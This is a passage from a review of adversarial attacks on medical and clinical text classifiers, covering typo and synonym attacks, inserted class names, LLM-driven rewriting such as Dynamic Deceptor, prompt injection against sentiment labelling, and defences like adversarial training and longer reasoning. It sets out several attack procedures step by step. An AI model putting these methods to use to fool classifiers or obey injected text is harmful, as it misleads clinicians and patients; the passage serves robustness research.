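The summaries averaged about 1,400 tokens, so 30 typos affected roughly 2% of the text. In one summary, ten typos reduced the number of correct codes in the top five from four to one. The typos included "tacheostomy" for "tracheostomy" and "pneumothroax" for "pneumothorax", which any clinician could still read.

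Thirty typos did more than four times as much damage when the attacker chose their positions as when the positions were random. Raja and Tuwani treat the random typos as a simulation of ordinary typing errors and conclude that the network is somewhat robust to them. One reason is that most words in a discharge summary have little to do with its codes. If 50 of the 1,400 words matter, thirty random typos would hit about one of them, while an attacker can put all thirty in words that matter.

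Repetition probably also makes accidental typos less harmful. For each pattern it has learned, this kind of network keeps only the strongest match in the whole document, so if a doctor misspells "tracheostomy" once, a correctly spelled mention elsewhere can still supply the match. An attacker can misspell both mentions, as happened in the summary with the ten typos.

The random version is an imperfect model of accidental typos. It still tried every typo of the chosen word and kept the most harmful one, although this may not have mattered much because the network treated nearly all unfamiliar spellings as the same "unknown" token. More seriously, real typos don't fall evenly across the text. People are more likely to misspell "cholecystectomy" than "patient", and the difficult words often determine the codes. Ordinary typos may therefore do more harm than the random column suggests.

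The gradient column may also make the network look more robust than it is. For a single summary, top-five precision can change only in steps of 0.2, so many candidate typos tie and the search has little basis for choosing between them. The attack also inserted a typo even when no candidate lowered precision. On a few summaries the typo improved the coding, in one case raising the number of correct codes in the top five from one to four. Raja and Tuwani say that fixing this would have lowered precision further, but they ran out of time.

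In *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020) tested how typos in medical terms affect models that mark the names of diseases and chemicals in abstracts of medical papers. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of marked names that are right with the share of true names that the model found. They put one random typo in each medical term, without searching for the most damaging one.

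Swapping two neighbouring letters in each term lowered the F1 score for diseases from 0.828 to 0.467, and replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key lowered it to 0.360. For chemicals, the score fell from 0.894 to 0.728 with swapped letters and 0.578 with neighbouring keys. A model can therefore do badly on typos that were not chosen to fool it. These results are not directly comparable with those from the experiment on assigning codes to long documents, because a model that must mark a particular word depends on that word far more.

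### Replacing drug and disease names

Word-substitution attacks handle medical names poorly. Most attacks replace one word at a time, but a name such as "colorectal adenoma" is a single term made up of more than one word. Masked language models also often predict the wrong name. In a sentence about the antipsychotic drug clozapine, BAE replaced "clozapine" with "hydrochloride" and "pulmonary eosinophilia" with "pulmonary disease".

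Mondal (2021), in *BBAEG*, took replacements from medical ontologies instead. An ontology is a structured catalogue of the concepts in a field, and it usually lists the different names for each one. The attack has black-box access and targets classifiers that decide whether a text mentions an adverse drug event, meaning harm from a drug. It works as follows:

1. A program finds the names of drugs and diseases in the text, including names of several words. It links each drug to DrugBank and each disease to MeSH, the subject headings of the US National Library of Medicine, and collects their synonyms.
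2. The attack ranks the words by importance, as TextFooler does.
3. Starting with the most important word, it tries synonyms from the ontology if the word belongs to a medical name. For any other word it tries BERT's ten best predictions, after filtering them by part of speech and sentence similarity.
4. If no synonym changes the label, it tries typos, either by moving two characters within the word or by adding characters at its beginning or end.
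5. If that fails too and the word contains a number, it spells the number out.
6. If the label still hasn't changed, it keeps the edit that did the most damage and goes on to the next word.

The replacements most likely to preserve the meaning come first. One of Mondal's examples is a report of a 21-year-old who developed rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, in the 19th week of taking clozapine for schizophrenia. The synonym step changed "clozapine" to "clozapinum" and "schizophrenia" to "dementia praecox". The typo step produced "clpazoine", and the number step produced "twenty-one-year-old" and "nineteenth week". Mondal shows each kind of edit separately, and in each case the classifier stopped detecting an adverse event.

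The table gives accuracy on tweets before and after three attacks. BioBERT is a version of BERT trained on biomedical papers, SciBERT is one trained on scientific papers, and ClinicalBERT is one trained on clinical notes.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | After TextFooler | After BAE | After Mondal's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83% | 52% | 50% | 44% |
| RoBERTa | 82% | 66% | 63% | 57% |
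| BioBERT | 86% | 51% | 48% | 37% |
| SciBERT | 85% | 45% | 43% | 38% |
| ClinicalBERT | 81% | 47% | 48% | 46% |

Mondal's attack changed 13% of the words in tweets to fool BioBERT and 19% to fool RoBERTa. On a second collection of medical sentences, BioBERT's accuracy fell from 87% to 45% and RoBERTa's from 86% to 70%. When Mondal tested the steps separately, synonyms from the ontologies lowered accuracy by an average of 35 percentage points and moving characters within words lowered it by 38. The ontologies were therefore not essential for lowering accuracy, and the main benefit of the synonyms was that the edited text read better.

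Two biomedical experts judged 100 edited texts from each attack and dataset. Their labels matched the original ones for 94% of the tweets and 90% of the sentences edited by Mondal's attack, compared with 85% and 78% for TextFooler. They rated the naturalness of Mondal's edits 4.23 and 4.56 out of 5, and TextFooler's 3.78 and 3.55. The naturalness rating combined grammar with similarity to the original, so a fluent sentence that altered a medical detail could still score well. The panel's size is uncertain, because the paper mentions two experts in one place and 50 annotations per sample in another.

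### Testing the medical synonyms

Mondal's experts checked whether the edited text still said a drug had caused harm, which is a much weaker condition than preserving what the text says about the patient. The table shows the difference with published edits. Four come from Mondal and one from Araujo and colleagues. Another comes from *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, in which Moradi and Samwald (2021) attacked four medical versions of BERT and RoBERTa on five tasks. The last comes from the experiment on explanations.

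| Original | Edited | Source | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21-year-old | twenty-one-year-old | Mondal | None |
| clozapine | clozapinum | Mondal | Same drug, under a Latin name that English notes don't use |
| schizophrenia | dementia praecox | Mondal | An obsolete name that a modern reader could take for dementia |
| pulmonary eosinophilia | Loeffler syndrome | Mondal | One form of the condition in place of the whole group |
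| warfarin | potassium warfarin | Araujo and colleagues | One salt of the drug, or apparently two treatments |
| acute STEMI | severe STEMI | Moradi and Samwald | Severity in place of sudden onset |
| sexual dysfunction | nerve dysfunction | Ivankay and colleagues | A different side effect |

"Dementia praecox" is a nineteenth-century term that "schizophrenia" replaced in the early twentieth century. The edited sentence still reports that the patient developed rhabdomyolysis while taking clozapine, so the correct label is the same and the edit is an adversarial example for this task. It would be a poor edit in a patient's record because a reader could confuse schizophrenia with dementia. Clozapine is a standard treatment for schizophrenia, but like other antipsychotics, it carries a warning about higher mortality in elderly patients with dementia.

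The Loeffler example is weaker. Loeffler syndrome is a usually short-lived form of pulmonary eosinophilia, often due to parasites, so the edit adds a diagnosis missing from the original. The original label is also debatable. The sentence describes a "successful challenge" with clozapine in someone with a history of the condition, which normally means that the patient took the drug without trouble. It mentions an adverse event only if the reader assumes that clozapine caused the earlier illness. BERT's new prediction, that the sentence mentions no adverse event, is therefore not clearly wrong.

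Both replacements come from MeSH, a catalogue designed to help people find journal articles, where a search for an old name or a narrower condition should lead to the right heading. Terms that are equivalent for searching may not be interchangeable in a diagnosis. An attack on clinical notes would need a stricter list, such as pairs of names that clinicians had approved for that type of document.

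The STEMI example has a similar problem to the "sappy motorbike" review. A STEMI is a type of heart attack that doctors recognise by a feature of the heart's electrical trace called ST elevation. The model had to decide whether the test results in one sentence implied that the patient had "an acute STEMI". After the attack changed "acute" to "severe", the model's answer was no longer yes. Moradi and Samwald count this as an error, but the new answer may be right because the results did not indicate severity.

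Moradi and Samwald's version of TextFooler took its candidate replacements from word embeddings trained on medical articles, but without the adjustment that Jin and colleagues used to keep opposites apart. They then checked sentence similarity with a medical model. These safeguards can miss the difference between "acute" and "severe", just as general ones can miss the difference between "mild" and "severe". In Ivankay and colleagues' example, changing "sexual dysfunction" to "nerve dysfunction" scored 0.93 on a medical similarity measure.

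Unfamiliar names can cause a model to make errors whether or not they are true synonyms. When Araujo and colleagues replaced medical names with synonyms from an ontology, the F1 score for diseases fell from 0.828 to 0.345, lower than with either kind of typo. The score for chemicals fell less, from 0.894 to 0.741.

In *Breaking BERT*, Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021) replaced each disease or drug name with a different one. The correct label did not change, because the task was only to mark the name and classify it as a disease or a chemical. Among the names that BERT had labelled correctly, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time. It could try up to 50 replacements and needed only one to work, so this does not mean that BERT fails on 99% of names. But the successful replacements were significantly rarer in the training data than the originals, which suggests that BERT relied on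 names it had been trained on. This would also explain why a classifier that handles "clozapine" correctly fails on "clozapinum".

### Adding the name of a cancer

In *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification*, Fatehi, Alasad and Alawad (2023) used much cruder edits. Their convolutional network classified pathology reports into 25 cancer types, mostly by the organ affected. They used 6,360 reports from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and set aside a fifth for testing. The attack needed no queries or gradients. It inserted class names, such as "breast", into every test report or changed the names already there.

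The table shows micro-F1, which equals the share of reports classified correctly when each report has one label. The last column gives results for a second network, which the researchers trained on reports with all class names removed.

| Edit to the reports | Original network | Network trained without class names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.962 | 0.954 |
| One "breast" at the end | 0.800 | |
| Three "breast" at the end | 0.234 | 0.954 |
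| Five "breast" at the end | 0.149 | |
| Twenty "breast" at random positions | 0.405 | |
| Three "sarcoma" at the end | 0.759 | 0.954 |
| All class names replaced with "breast" | 0.377 | 0.958 |
| Three class names misspelled | 0.923 | 0.958 |

The network's design may explain why three copies of "breast" at the end of a report did more harm than twenty at random positions. It compares each pattern with runs of three, four or five words and keeps only the strongest match in the report. Three copies in a row fill a three-word window, and five fill the largest one. Further copies create no stronger match, consistent with the finding that twenty at the end did exactly as much damage as five. Scattered copies share their windows with ordinary words, which would weaken the match. The same design probably protected the coding network from a few accidental typos, but it leaves this network vulnerable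 to a short run of added words.

"Breast" was also more damaging than "sarcoma" because it was one of the most common classes. Fatehi and colleagues explain that the network had become biased towards common classes and towards class names that appeared often in the reports.

These edits do not preserve meaning as a synonym is supposed to. Adding "breast" three times to a lung cancer report introduces a second organ. A pathologist would probably still say "lung", so the correct label may stay the same, but might also wonder whether the patient had an earlier breast cancer or whether text from another report had slipped in. Fatehi and colleagues argue that such additions are hard to notice because pathology reports are fragmentary and join several fields. That may be true of one stray word, but they did not report testing this with readers.

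Replacing the class names is a bigger problem because it can change the correct label. If every "lung" in a report becomes "breast", the text now describes breast cancer, except where other details contradict it. The experiment counts a prediction of "breast" as an error, even though it fits the edited text. The fall from 0.962 to 0.377 therefore includes both mistakes and correct classifications of the edited reports.

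The misspellings come closest to adversarial examples in the strict sense. Fatehi and colleagues scrambled or deleted letters in "breast", "sarcoma" and "leukemia/lymphoma" wherever they appeared, and micro-F1 fell by about four percentage points. All four methods of misspelling gave identical scores, as expected if the network converted every variant to "unknown".

Removing the class names before training solved the problem almost by definition, because a network that never receives the word "breast" cannot react to extra copies of it. Surprisingly, this reduced performance on unedited reports by less than one percentage point. Other words in a pathology report evidently give the network enough information to identify the cancer.

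An attacker who knew about the filter could switch to words it doesn't remove. "Mammary" or "mastectomy" might push the second network towards "breast" in the same way, but Fatehi and colleagues tested only class names. The filter is also hard to adapt to sentiment, because removing every word strongly associated with a positive or negative label would remove much of the evidence the classifier needs.

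### Models trained on medical text

Moradi and Samwald found large drops even in models trained on millions of medical texts, which might be expected to handle unusual terms and typos better. Across five tasks, character edits lowered scores by an average of 21 percentage points and word edits by 18.9, from a starting level of about 88%. The drops were largest when models sorted sentences from research abstracts by their role, such as "methods" or "results", at 25.2 points for character edits and 22.8 for word edits.

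The experiments conflict on which kind of medical training helps. In Moradi and Samwald's results, the model trained on hospital notes kept the highest scores on the two clinical tasks, but its average loss across all tasks was almost the same as the other models'. In Mondal's results, BioBERT and SciBERT lost more accuracy than ordinary BERT, while ClinicalBERT lost about as much as ordinary BERT. Mondal suggests that BioBERT and SciBERT were more sensitive because their training had already covered the vocabulary, but that explanation doesn't fit ClinicalBERT well.

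Araujo and colleagues compared a model trained on abstracts with one trained on both abstracts and hospital notes. On chemical names, the model trained with notes handled swapped letters better (F1 of 0.728 versus 0.583) but neighbouring-key errors worse (0.578 versus 0.708). There is no obvious reason for notes to help with one kind of typo and hurt with the other, so part of the difference may be chance. Medical pretraining did not reliably protect these models, and the larger medical language models that came later need to be tested separately.

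Training on edited examples had a clearer effect. In Moradi and Samwald's experiments, it raised scores by 11.3 percentage points on average on edited text and by 2.4 on unedited text. The score of Araujo and colleagues' disease recogniser rose from 0.345 to 0.808 on synonyms but fell slightly on the original text, from 0.828 to 0.805. However, the synonyms in training and testing came from the same ontology, so the recogniser may have learned that list without getting better at unfamiliar names.

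### What is different about clinical language

Clinical notes contain many typos, which Raja and Tuwani attribute to the speed at which clinicians write. Araujo and colleagues, who worked with published abstracts, call misspellings unusual in medical texts. A spelling checker can expose an edited film review, but Fatehi and colleagues point out that this defence doesn't work when unaltered documents are also full of errors. If clinicians mistype 2% of their words, a 1,400-word summary already has 28 typos, nearly as many as the 30 that Raja and Tuwani's attack inserted.

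A small edit is more likely to change the meaning of an abbreviation than of a full word. "Tacheostomy" can only be read as "tracheostomy". But Raja and Tuwani's attack also changed "cabg", a heart bypass operation, to "cbg", which can stand for a blood glucose test. In another summary, it changed "tfs", meaning tube feeds, to "tfts", a common abbreviation for thyroid function tests. A doctor could probably work out both from the surrounding text, but a spelling checker would accept them because the edited versions are also valid abbreviations.

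Changing one word of a medical name can change the disease. An adenoma is a benign tumour and a carcinoma is a malignant one, but a masked language model could easily produce "colorectal carcinoma" as a substitute for "colorectal adenoma". Even a change that a clinician would understand may look wrong, as when Moradi and Samwald's attack turned "ST elevation" into "ST increase". Rewriting "type 1 diabetes" as "type one diabetes" is safe, but changing the number itself gives a different disease.

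Clinical documents can also be very long. The discharge summaries that Ivankay and colleagues used averaged 2,500 words, so an attack that edits 2% of the words can change 50 in a typical summary. Long documents take more time to attack, which limits the experiments. Raja and Tuwani needed 8 to 16 hours to run one attack on 1,725 summaries, and the study of medical specialties tested only 200 texts at a time.

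Clinical notes often express negation with an ordinary verb such as "denies", which means that the patient reports not having a symptom or not taking a drug. Stop-word lists that protect "not" from replacement may not include "denies", and WordNet lists "refuse" as a synonym of "deny". Swapping the two verbs changes "Patient denies blood thinners", in which the patient says they take none, to "Patient refuses blood thinners", in which a doctor offered them and the patient said no.

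Negation can also make the classifier wrong before the attack starts. The linear classifier from the first section would give the note "pleasant, denies pain" a score of 1.2 - 1.6 = -0.4 and label it negative, because it has no weight for "denies" and scores "pain" as if the patient had it. Misspelling "pain" would raise the score to +1.2 and change the label to positive, which is the better label. An attack program that assumed the original label was correct would record this change as a successful attack.

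## Large language models used as classifiers

A hospital can now sort its notes by sentiment without training a classifier, by sending each note to a general-purpose language model with an instruction such as "Is the nurse's attitude to this patient positive or negative? Answer in one word." Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model gets no labelled examples of the task. Most of the attacks described so far targeted small models trained for a single task, and their success rates may not apply to a model that works from an instruction.

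### What changes when the model works from an instruction

A fine-tuned classifier returns a probability for each label. A prompted model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary and writes an answer, which a program matches to a label. People who run the model on their own computers can still calculate label scores. If "positive" has a probability of 0.42 and "negative" 0.28, with the rest spread over other words, the score for "positive" is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.28) = 0.6. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) used this method with the letters A to D to attack models answering multiple-choice questions.

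Online services often return only the model's answer (hard-label access), without the scores TextFooler uses to rank words. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) instead prompts the model to state how confident it is. If the stated confidence in "positive" falls from 90% to 70% when "settled" replaces "comfortable", the attack has found a useful replacement. A language model's stated confidence is often inaccurate, but the search only needs it to fall as the model gets closer to changing its answer. In tests on two models and three datasets, the method did better than earlier hard-label word-substitution attacks.

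The model's input includes the instruction as well as the note, so a developer who rewords the instruction can change the label even if the note stays the same. An attacker usually doesn't know the instruction, and an edit that works with one wording may fail with another.

Many models also choose their words partly at random, so the same note can get different labels on different runs. A changed label is evidence that the edit caused the change only if the original note keeps its label across repeated runs. For this reason, *perturber* (2026), a service that generates edited texts for testing language models, includes the unedited text as a baseline.

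Queries to a large model also cost more than queries to a smaller one. TextFooler averages 1,134 queries per full-length film review, and at that rate an attacker would have to submit about 244,000 words to change one label.

### Rewriting a text until the label changes

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, used language models to write adversarial texts against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two general models from 2024. The two models had to recognise spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political claims. None of these was a sentiment task, though detecting toxic comments has a lot in common with detecting negative reviews.

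The paper's main attack, Dynamic Deceptor, first prompts a model to explain why the text got its label. The explanation might be that "free offer" is typical of spam. A model turns this explanation into advice for a rewrite, follows the advice, and scores the result's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. The attack succeeds if the target's label changes and the similarity score reaches a threshold (7 when GPT-4o scored, 6 when Llama did). Otherwise, the attack revises the advice and tries again, for up to eight rounds. It needs only the target's label, and an attack using GPT-4o cost about seven cents per text.

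Sultana and colleagues compared it with PromptAttack, a 2023 method that gives a language model fixed instructions to add typos, swap in synonyms or paraphrase. The table shows the attack success rates on texts that the target had classified correctly.

| | GPT-4o, PromptAttack | GPT-4o, Dynamic Deceptor | Llama-3-70B, PromptAttack | Llama-3-70B, Dynamic Deceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 1.00% | 51.51% | 0.00% | 63.54% |
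| Spam, second collection | 0.00% | 47.36% | 0.00% | 61.28% |
| Hate speech | 0.00% | 96.81% | 1.14% | 98.88% |
| Toxic comments | 0.00% | 75.00% | 0.00% | 86.00% |
| False claims | 1.15% | 65.48% | 0.00% | 100.00% |

The successful rewrites go beyond small edits, and some change the correct label. One offensive tweet used a slur for a woman and rated her 6 out of 10. The rewrite replaced the slur with "this person", which removed much of what had made the tweet hateful. Another rewrite changed the false claim that a congressman was "responsible for" a federal loan guarantee to say that he "supported" it, a weaker claim that could be true. GPT-4o's new labels for such texts may well be correct.

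The spam results are more convincing, because a message can remain spam however much its wording changes. One text message gave a number to call about "an important customer service announcement". The rewrite gave the same number but replaced the announcement with a made-up change to the reader's monthly bill. It still served the sender's purpose, but its cosine similarity to the original was only 0.29.

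Across the datasets, the average similarity was between 0.46 and 0.65 for GPT-4o's rewrites, and as low as 0.10 for Llama's rewrites of hate speech. Sultana and colleagues distrust this measure because it gives 0.82 to two sentences that call a project "a complete success" and "a complete failure", while GPT-4o rates their similarity 1 out of 10. Such measures are known to have trouble with opposites, but this doesn't show that low-scoring rewrites keep the original meaning. When the researchers inspected the rewrites, they noticed that many were less aggressive than the originals and that some spam had lost its links. They did not count these cases, so it is unclear how many of the successful attacks are valid.

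The near-zero rates for PromptAttack are limited evidence that models resist small edits, because its edits were largely unguided. Random typos hardly affected the older word-level classifier that Gao and colleagues tested either. Sultana and colleagues also chose clear-cut texts, such as severely toxic comments and claims that fact-checkers had given their worst rating. Such texts are probably far from the boundary between labels, so a small edit is unlikely to change the prediction.

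In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that look up evidence for a claim and then label it true or false. Against the systems built on large language models, word and character edits succeeded at most 3.90% of the time, while model-written rewrites succeeded 19.95% to 40.34% of the time within ten queries. Automatic checks had to confirm that each rewrite kept the original's core claim.

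However, the systems returned only a label, so the word and character attacks had to search for edits using a substitute model, with no guarantee that these would work on the target. Jin and colleagues had found with film reviews that edits that fool one classifier often fail on another. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. It shows that small edits are hard to find without scores from the target, but not whether such edits exist.

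### Typos and synonyms on prompted models

Small edits remain very effective against fine-tuned classifiers. *SEP-Attack* (2026) reports success rates close to 100% against BERT on full-length film reviews. There is less evidence on prompted models, and it is more mixed.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports the broadest test, covering 41 models with downloadable weights. The models had to sort requests to a digital assistant by what the user wanted. The researchers edited 500 requests at random, without searching for edits that would cause errors. Among the 28 models that did reasonably well on the original requests, typos lowered accuracy the most. Swapping neighbouring words lowered it by an average of 2.2 percentage points, and removing punctuation made almost no difference.

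Converting the text to lower case had exactly zero effect on all 28 models. The most likely explanation is that the requests were already in lower case.

Accuracy on clean text was a poor predictor of how much typos reduced a model's accuracy. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, but typos lowered its accuracy by nearly nine times as many percentage points as they did for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a later model of about the same size. A hospital that chose its model by clean accuracy alone could therefore get one that handles hastily typed notes badly.

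Dubrovsky and colleagues searched for harmful edits with access to the models' probabilities. They ran BAE, which replaces words, and DeepWordBug, which misspells them, on 285 exam questions answered by three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Both attacks lowered accuracy moderately, though DeepWordBug generally lowered it less. The researchers conclude that modern language models cope better with misspellings than with changed words.

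This is plausible, because the models' training text contains many misspellings. But BAE's edits were among those that most often misled readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study. They may have changed the correct answers to some of the exam questions, in which case the models would be marked wrong for answering the new wording correctly.

The same doubt applies to *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), in which a language model graded students' answers. Typos and irrelevant extra words made the grades less accurate, paraphrasing had little effect, and synonym substitution reduced accuracy the most. The researchers examined two answers that the model had wrongly rejected and found that a substitution could alter the meaning or break the grammar, so a teacher might have marked such answers down too.

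The test edits in *perturber* still include invisible zero-width spaces and a direction control character that makes the text appear reversed in many viewers. Whether these characters change the answer depends on the model and on any cleaning before the text reaches it.

### Instructions hidden in the text

Prompted models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which doesn't affect fine-tuned classifiers because they don't take instructions. *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) measured how prompt injection affects sentiment classification.

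| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with an injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 85.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 89.0% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.0% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 73.0% | 50.0% |

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had the highest accuracy on unaltered text and the largest drop under attack. Sultana and colleagues also found that injection attacks succeeded against GPT-4o in at most 5.81% of cases per dataset, compared with 38% to 100% for Llama-3-70B. They attribute this to OpenAI training GPT-4o to prioritize the developer's instructions over text from users. That can't be the full explanation, since GPT-5 is also an OpenAI model and did far worse on sentiment.

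The wording of the labels also affected accuracy. The researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with other pairs of words, so that an injected command to answer "positive" would no longer name a valid label. With four pairs that had no clear link to sentiment, GPT-5's average accuracy under attack was only 23.34%. Replacement labels that carried a sentiment worked better than these for every model, but they beat the ordinary labels in only a third of the configurations.

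### Whether larger models resist better

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested models from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters on tasks that included film-review sentiment. Because the models were fine-tuned classifiers, the researchers could compare very small and very large ones fairly. Even the smallest classified 86.1% of unaltered film reviews correctly, compared with 95.5% for the largest in the same family.

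Their strongest attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of a text. Like HotFlip, it uses gradients to predict which token swaps will raise the loss, then tests the most promising ones. The added tokens are usually gibberish, so the correct label stays the same, but any reader would notice them.

Among undefended models classifying film reviews, larger ones were harder to attack. In the Pythia family, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size also made less difference in Qwen2.5, a newer family. Larger models are therefore not reliably harder to attack, and their robustness on a given task is uncertain without testing.

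Howe and colleagues then used adversarial training, in which they repeatedly attacked the model and added the attacked texts, with their correct labels, to its training data. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance, but their total computation was higher because each round required much more.

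They also asked who gains when both sides spend more. For a model of fixed size, let D be the computation spent on adversarial training and A the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. On spam, the results roughly followed

A ∝ D^s, with s below 1.

If s were 0.5, doubling D would multiply the compute an attacker needs by only 2^0.5, or about 1.4. An attacker who also doubled their compute would more than offset that increase. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it might disappear if the trend continues.

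Models trained against tokens added at the end of a text had no reliable defence when the tokens came at the beginning, whatever the model's size. Replacing a word in the middle of a sentence with a synonym is another kind of edit. Yang and colleagues (2024), cited by Howe and colleagues, used a substitution attack and found some improvement with model size.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini from attacks without adversarial training. In one experiment, the models solved arithmetic problems and had instructions to ignore any text between two markers. The attacker wrote text between the markers to make the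 model answer either 42 or the correct answer plus one. As the models reasoned for longer, the attacks succeeded less often, in many cases almost never.

The improvement depended on the task having a clear right answer. When the attacker asked for harmful content and the rules left room for interpretation, more reasoning did not reliably help, because the attacker could find a wording that arguably broke no rule. Labeling clinical sentiment is closer to interpreting such rules than to arithmetic, because clinicians often disagree about a note's label and longer reasoning can't settle who is right.

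Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in open models. QwQ-32B ignored injected instructions about 35% of the time with a budget of 100 reasoning tokens, and about 75% with 16,000. Wu and colleagues had prompted the model not to follow instructions in the data, and they explain that a longer chain of reasoning gave it more opportunity to apply that rule.

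This explanation gives a reason to doubt that reasoning protects against synonyms as well as it does against injected commands. A model can notice that an injected command conflicts with the developer's instruction, but replacing "comfortable" with "settled" creates no such conflict. Reasoning might still help if the model weighs the whole note instead of reacting to one word, but neither study tested this on text. Zaremba and colleagues tested altered images, which are closer to small edits, but they used special prompting for those tests, so the benefit of longer reasoning is harder to isolate.

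*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. If so, it should help more on a note with a few ordinary typos than on one that ends with ten tokens of gibberish.

Longer reasoning can also create a risk if outsiders can read it. Wu and colleagues counted how often the reasoning contained what the attacker wanted, regardless of the final answer. By this measure, one 14-billion-parameter model's resistance to injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. The direct danger to a sentiment classifier is small, because only the final label counts. But visible reasoning would show an attacker which words the model relied on, and Dynamic Deceptor uses that kind of explanation to plan its rewrites.

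### Drug and disease names in exam questions

In *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions from American and Indian medical exams. Choosing one of four options is a form of classification, but unlike the labels for a note, the options change with every question. The edit also leaves the patient's description unchanged and replaces one wrong option with the name of another drug or disease, which should make no difference to someone who knows the right answer.

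The attack picks the new name by its distance from the correct answer. If k is the correct answer, e_j a candidate name and h the cosine distance between their embeddings, the probability of choosing e_j is

p_j = h(k, e_j)^n / Σ h(k, e_i)^n,

where the sum is over all candidates. When n is 0, every name is equally likely. A negative n favours names close to the correct answer, and a positive n favours distant ones. With two candidates at distances of 0.2 and 0.4 and n = -2, the weights are 25 and 6.25, so the attack picks the closer name 80% of the time.

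The table shows results for questions about diseases in the American exam. The attack could try only one replacement per question.

| Model | Accuracy before the attack | Success rate, random name | Success rate, name close to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xxl (11B) | 34.5% | 12.2% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% |
| MedAlpaca-7B | 49.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| Palmyra-Med-20B | 44.1% | 16.9% | 21.5% |
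| JSL-MedLlama-3-8B-v2.0 | 77.1% | 9.5% | 18.5% |

The last three models had extra medical training, but it gave no clear protection. Larger size did not either, as Palmyra-Med-20B was easier to fool than MedAlpaca-7B, which has about a third as many parameters. Names far from the correct answer also fooled the models, and the same few obscure names did so repeatedly, including technetium Tc 99m exametazime, an imaging agent. This fits the earlier finding that BERT has trouble with rare disease and drug names.

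Some of the higher attack success rates are poor measures of medical knowledge. With eight attempts per question, the attack fooled Flan-T5-xl on 61.7% of disease questions from the Indian exam, but the model's accuracy on those questions was 26.1%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that guessed the right answer can easily switch to a wrong one when an option changes.

The replacement for a wrong answer option can also be correct. In one published example, a woman with a vitamin D deficiency takes the antidepressant phenelzine and develops a severe headache after a wine tasting. The model must choose what is most likely to be elevated. The expected answer is blood pressure, because phenelzine can react dangerously with some wines and foods. When the attack replaced one wrong option with "parathyroid hormone", the model answered incorrectly. But vitamin D deficiency commonly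 raises parathyroid hormone, so the edit had added a second defensible answer. Xian and colleagues also report that offering "diabetes" alongside the correct "diabetes II" could make a model answer incorrectly, although "diabetes" is only less specific.

### Old attacks against current models

Typos and synonym swaps that aren't tuned to a specific model now seem to have little effect on the best general models, at least when the text is easy to classify. Some of the protection against tuned edits comes from how companies offer their models. An online service can hide the model's scores, charge for each query and block suspicious accounts, which makes it harder to run a long search for edits that work.

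A hospital that runs a downloadable model on its own computers, perhaps to keep patients' records private, loses some of this protection. An attacker can download the same model, read its probabilities and search for as long as they like without querying the hospital's system, though they would still have to guess the hospital's instruction. Charmer, a search of this kind, used access to scores to reverse nearly all of Llama 2-Chat's sentiment labels.

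Llama 2-Chat dates from 2023, and newer models might do much better. GPT-5's sentiment result is more recent, but it concerns injected commands, so it doesn't show how newer models handle small edits. To test this directly, researchers could start with clinical notes that clinicians label the same way and submit each one to the model several times to measure how stable its label is. They would then search for small edits that change the label, using several wordings of the instruction, and ask the clinicians to label the edited notes without seeing the originals.

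## Detecting edited text

A hospital that cannot stop people from editing its notes might still try to detect the edits. A detector is a program that decides whether someone has edited an incoming text to fool the classifier. Its detection rate is the share of edited texts it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of unedited texts it flags. Most detectors compute a suspicion score and flag every text that scores above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates.

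Detection is hard because the detector has no original to compare with. In an earlier example, an attack turned "pleasant, comfortable, mild pain" into "agreeable, settled, mild pain". A nurse could have written those same words, and no program could tell that note from the edited one by the text alone. Each replacement is a valid word, and in a long note most of the words are the author's own. Searching for anything odd doesn't solve the problem either, because genuine text is often odd enough to make human readers suspicious.

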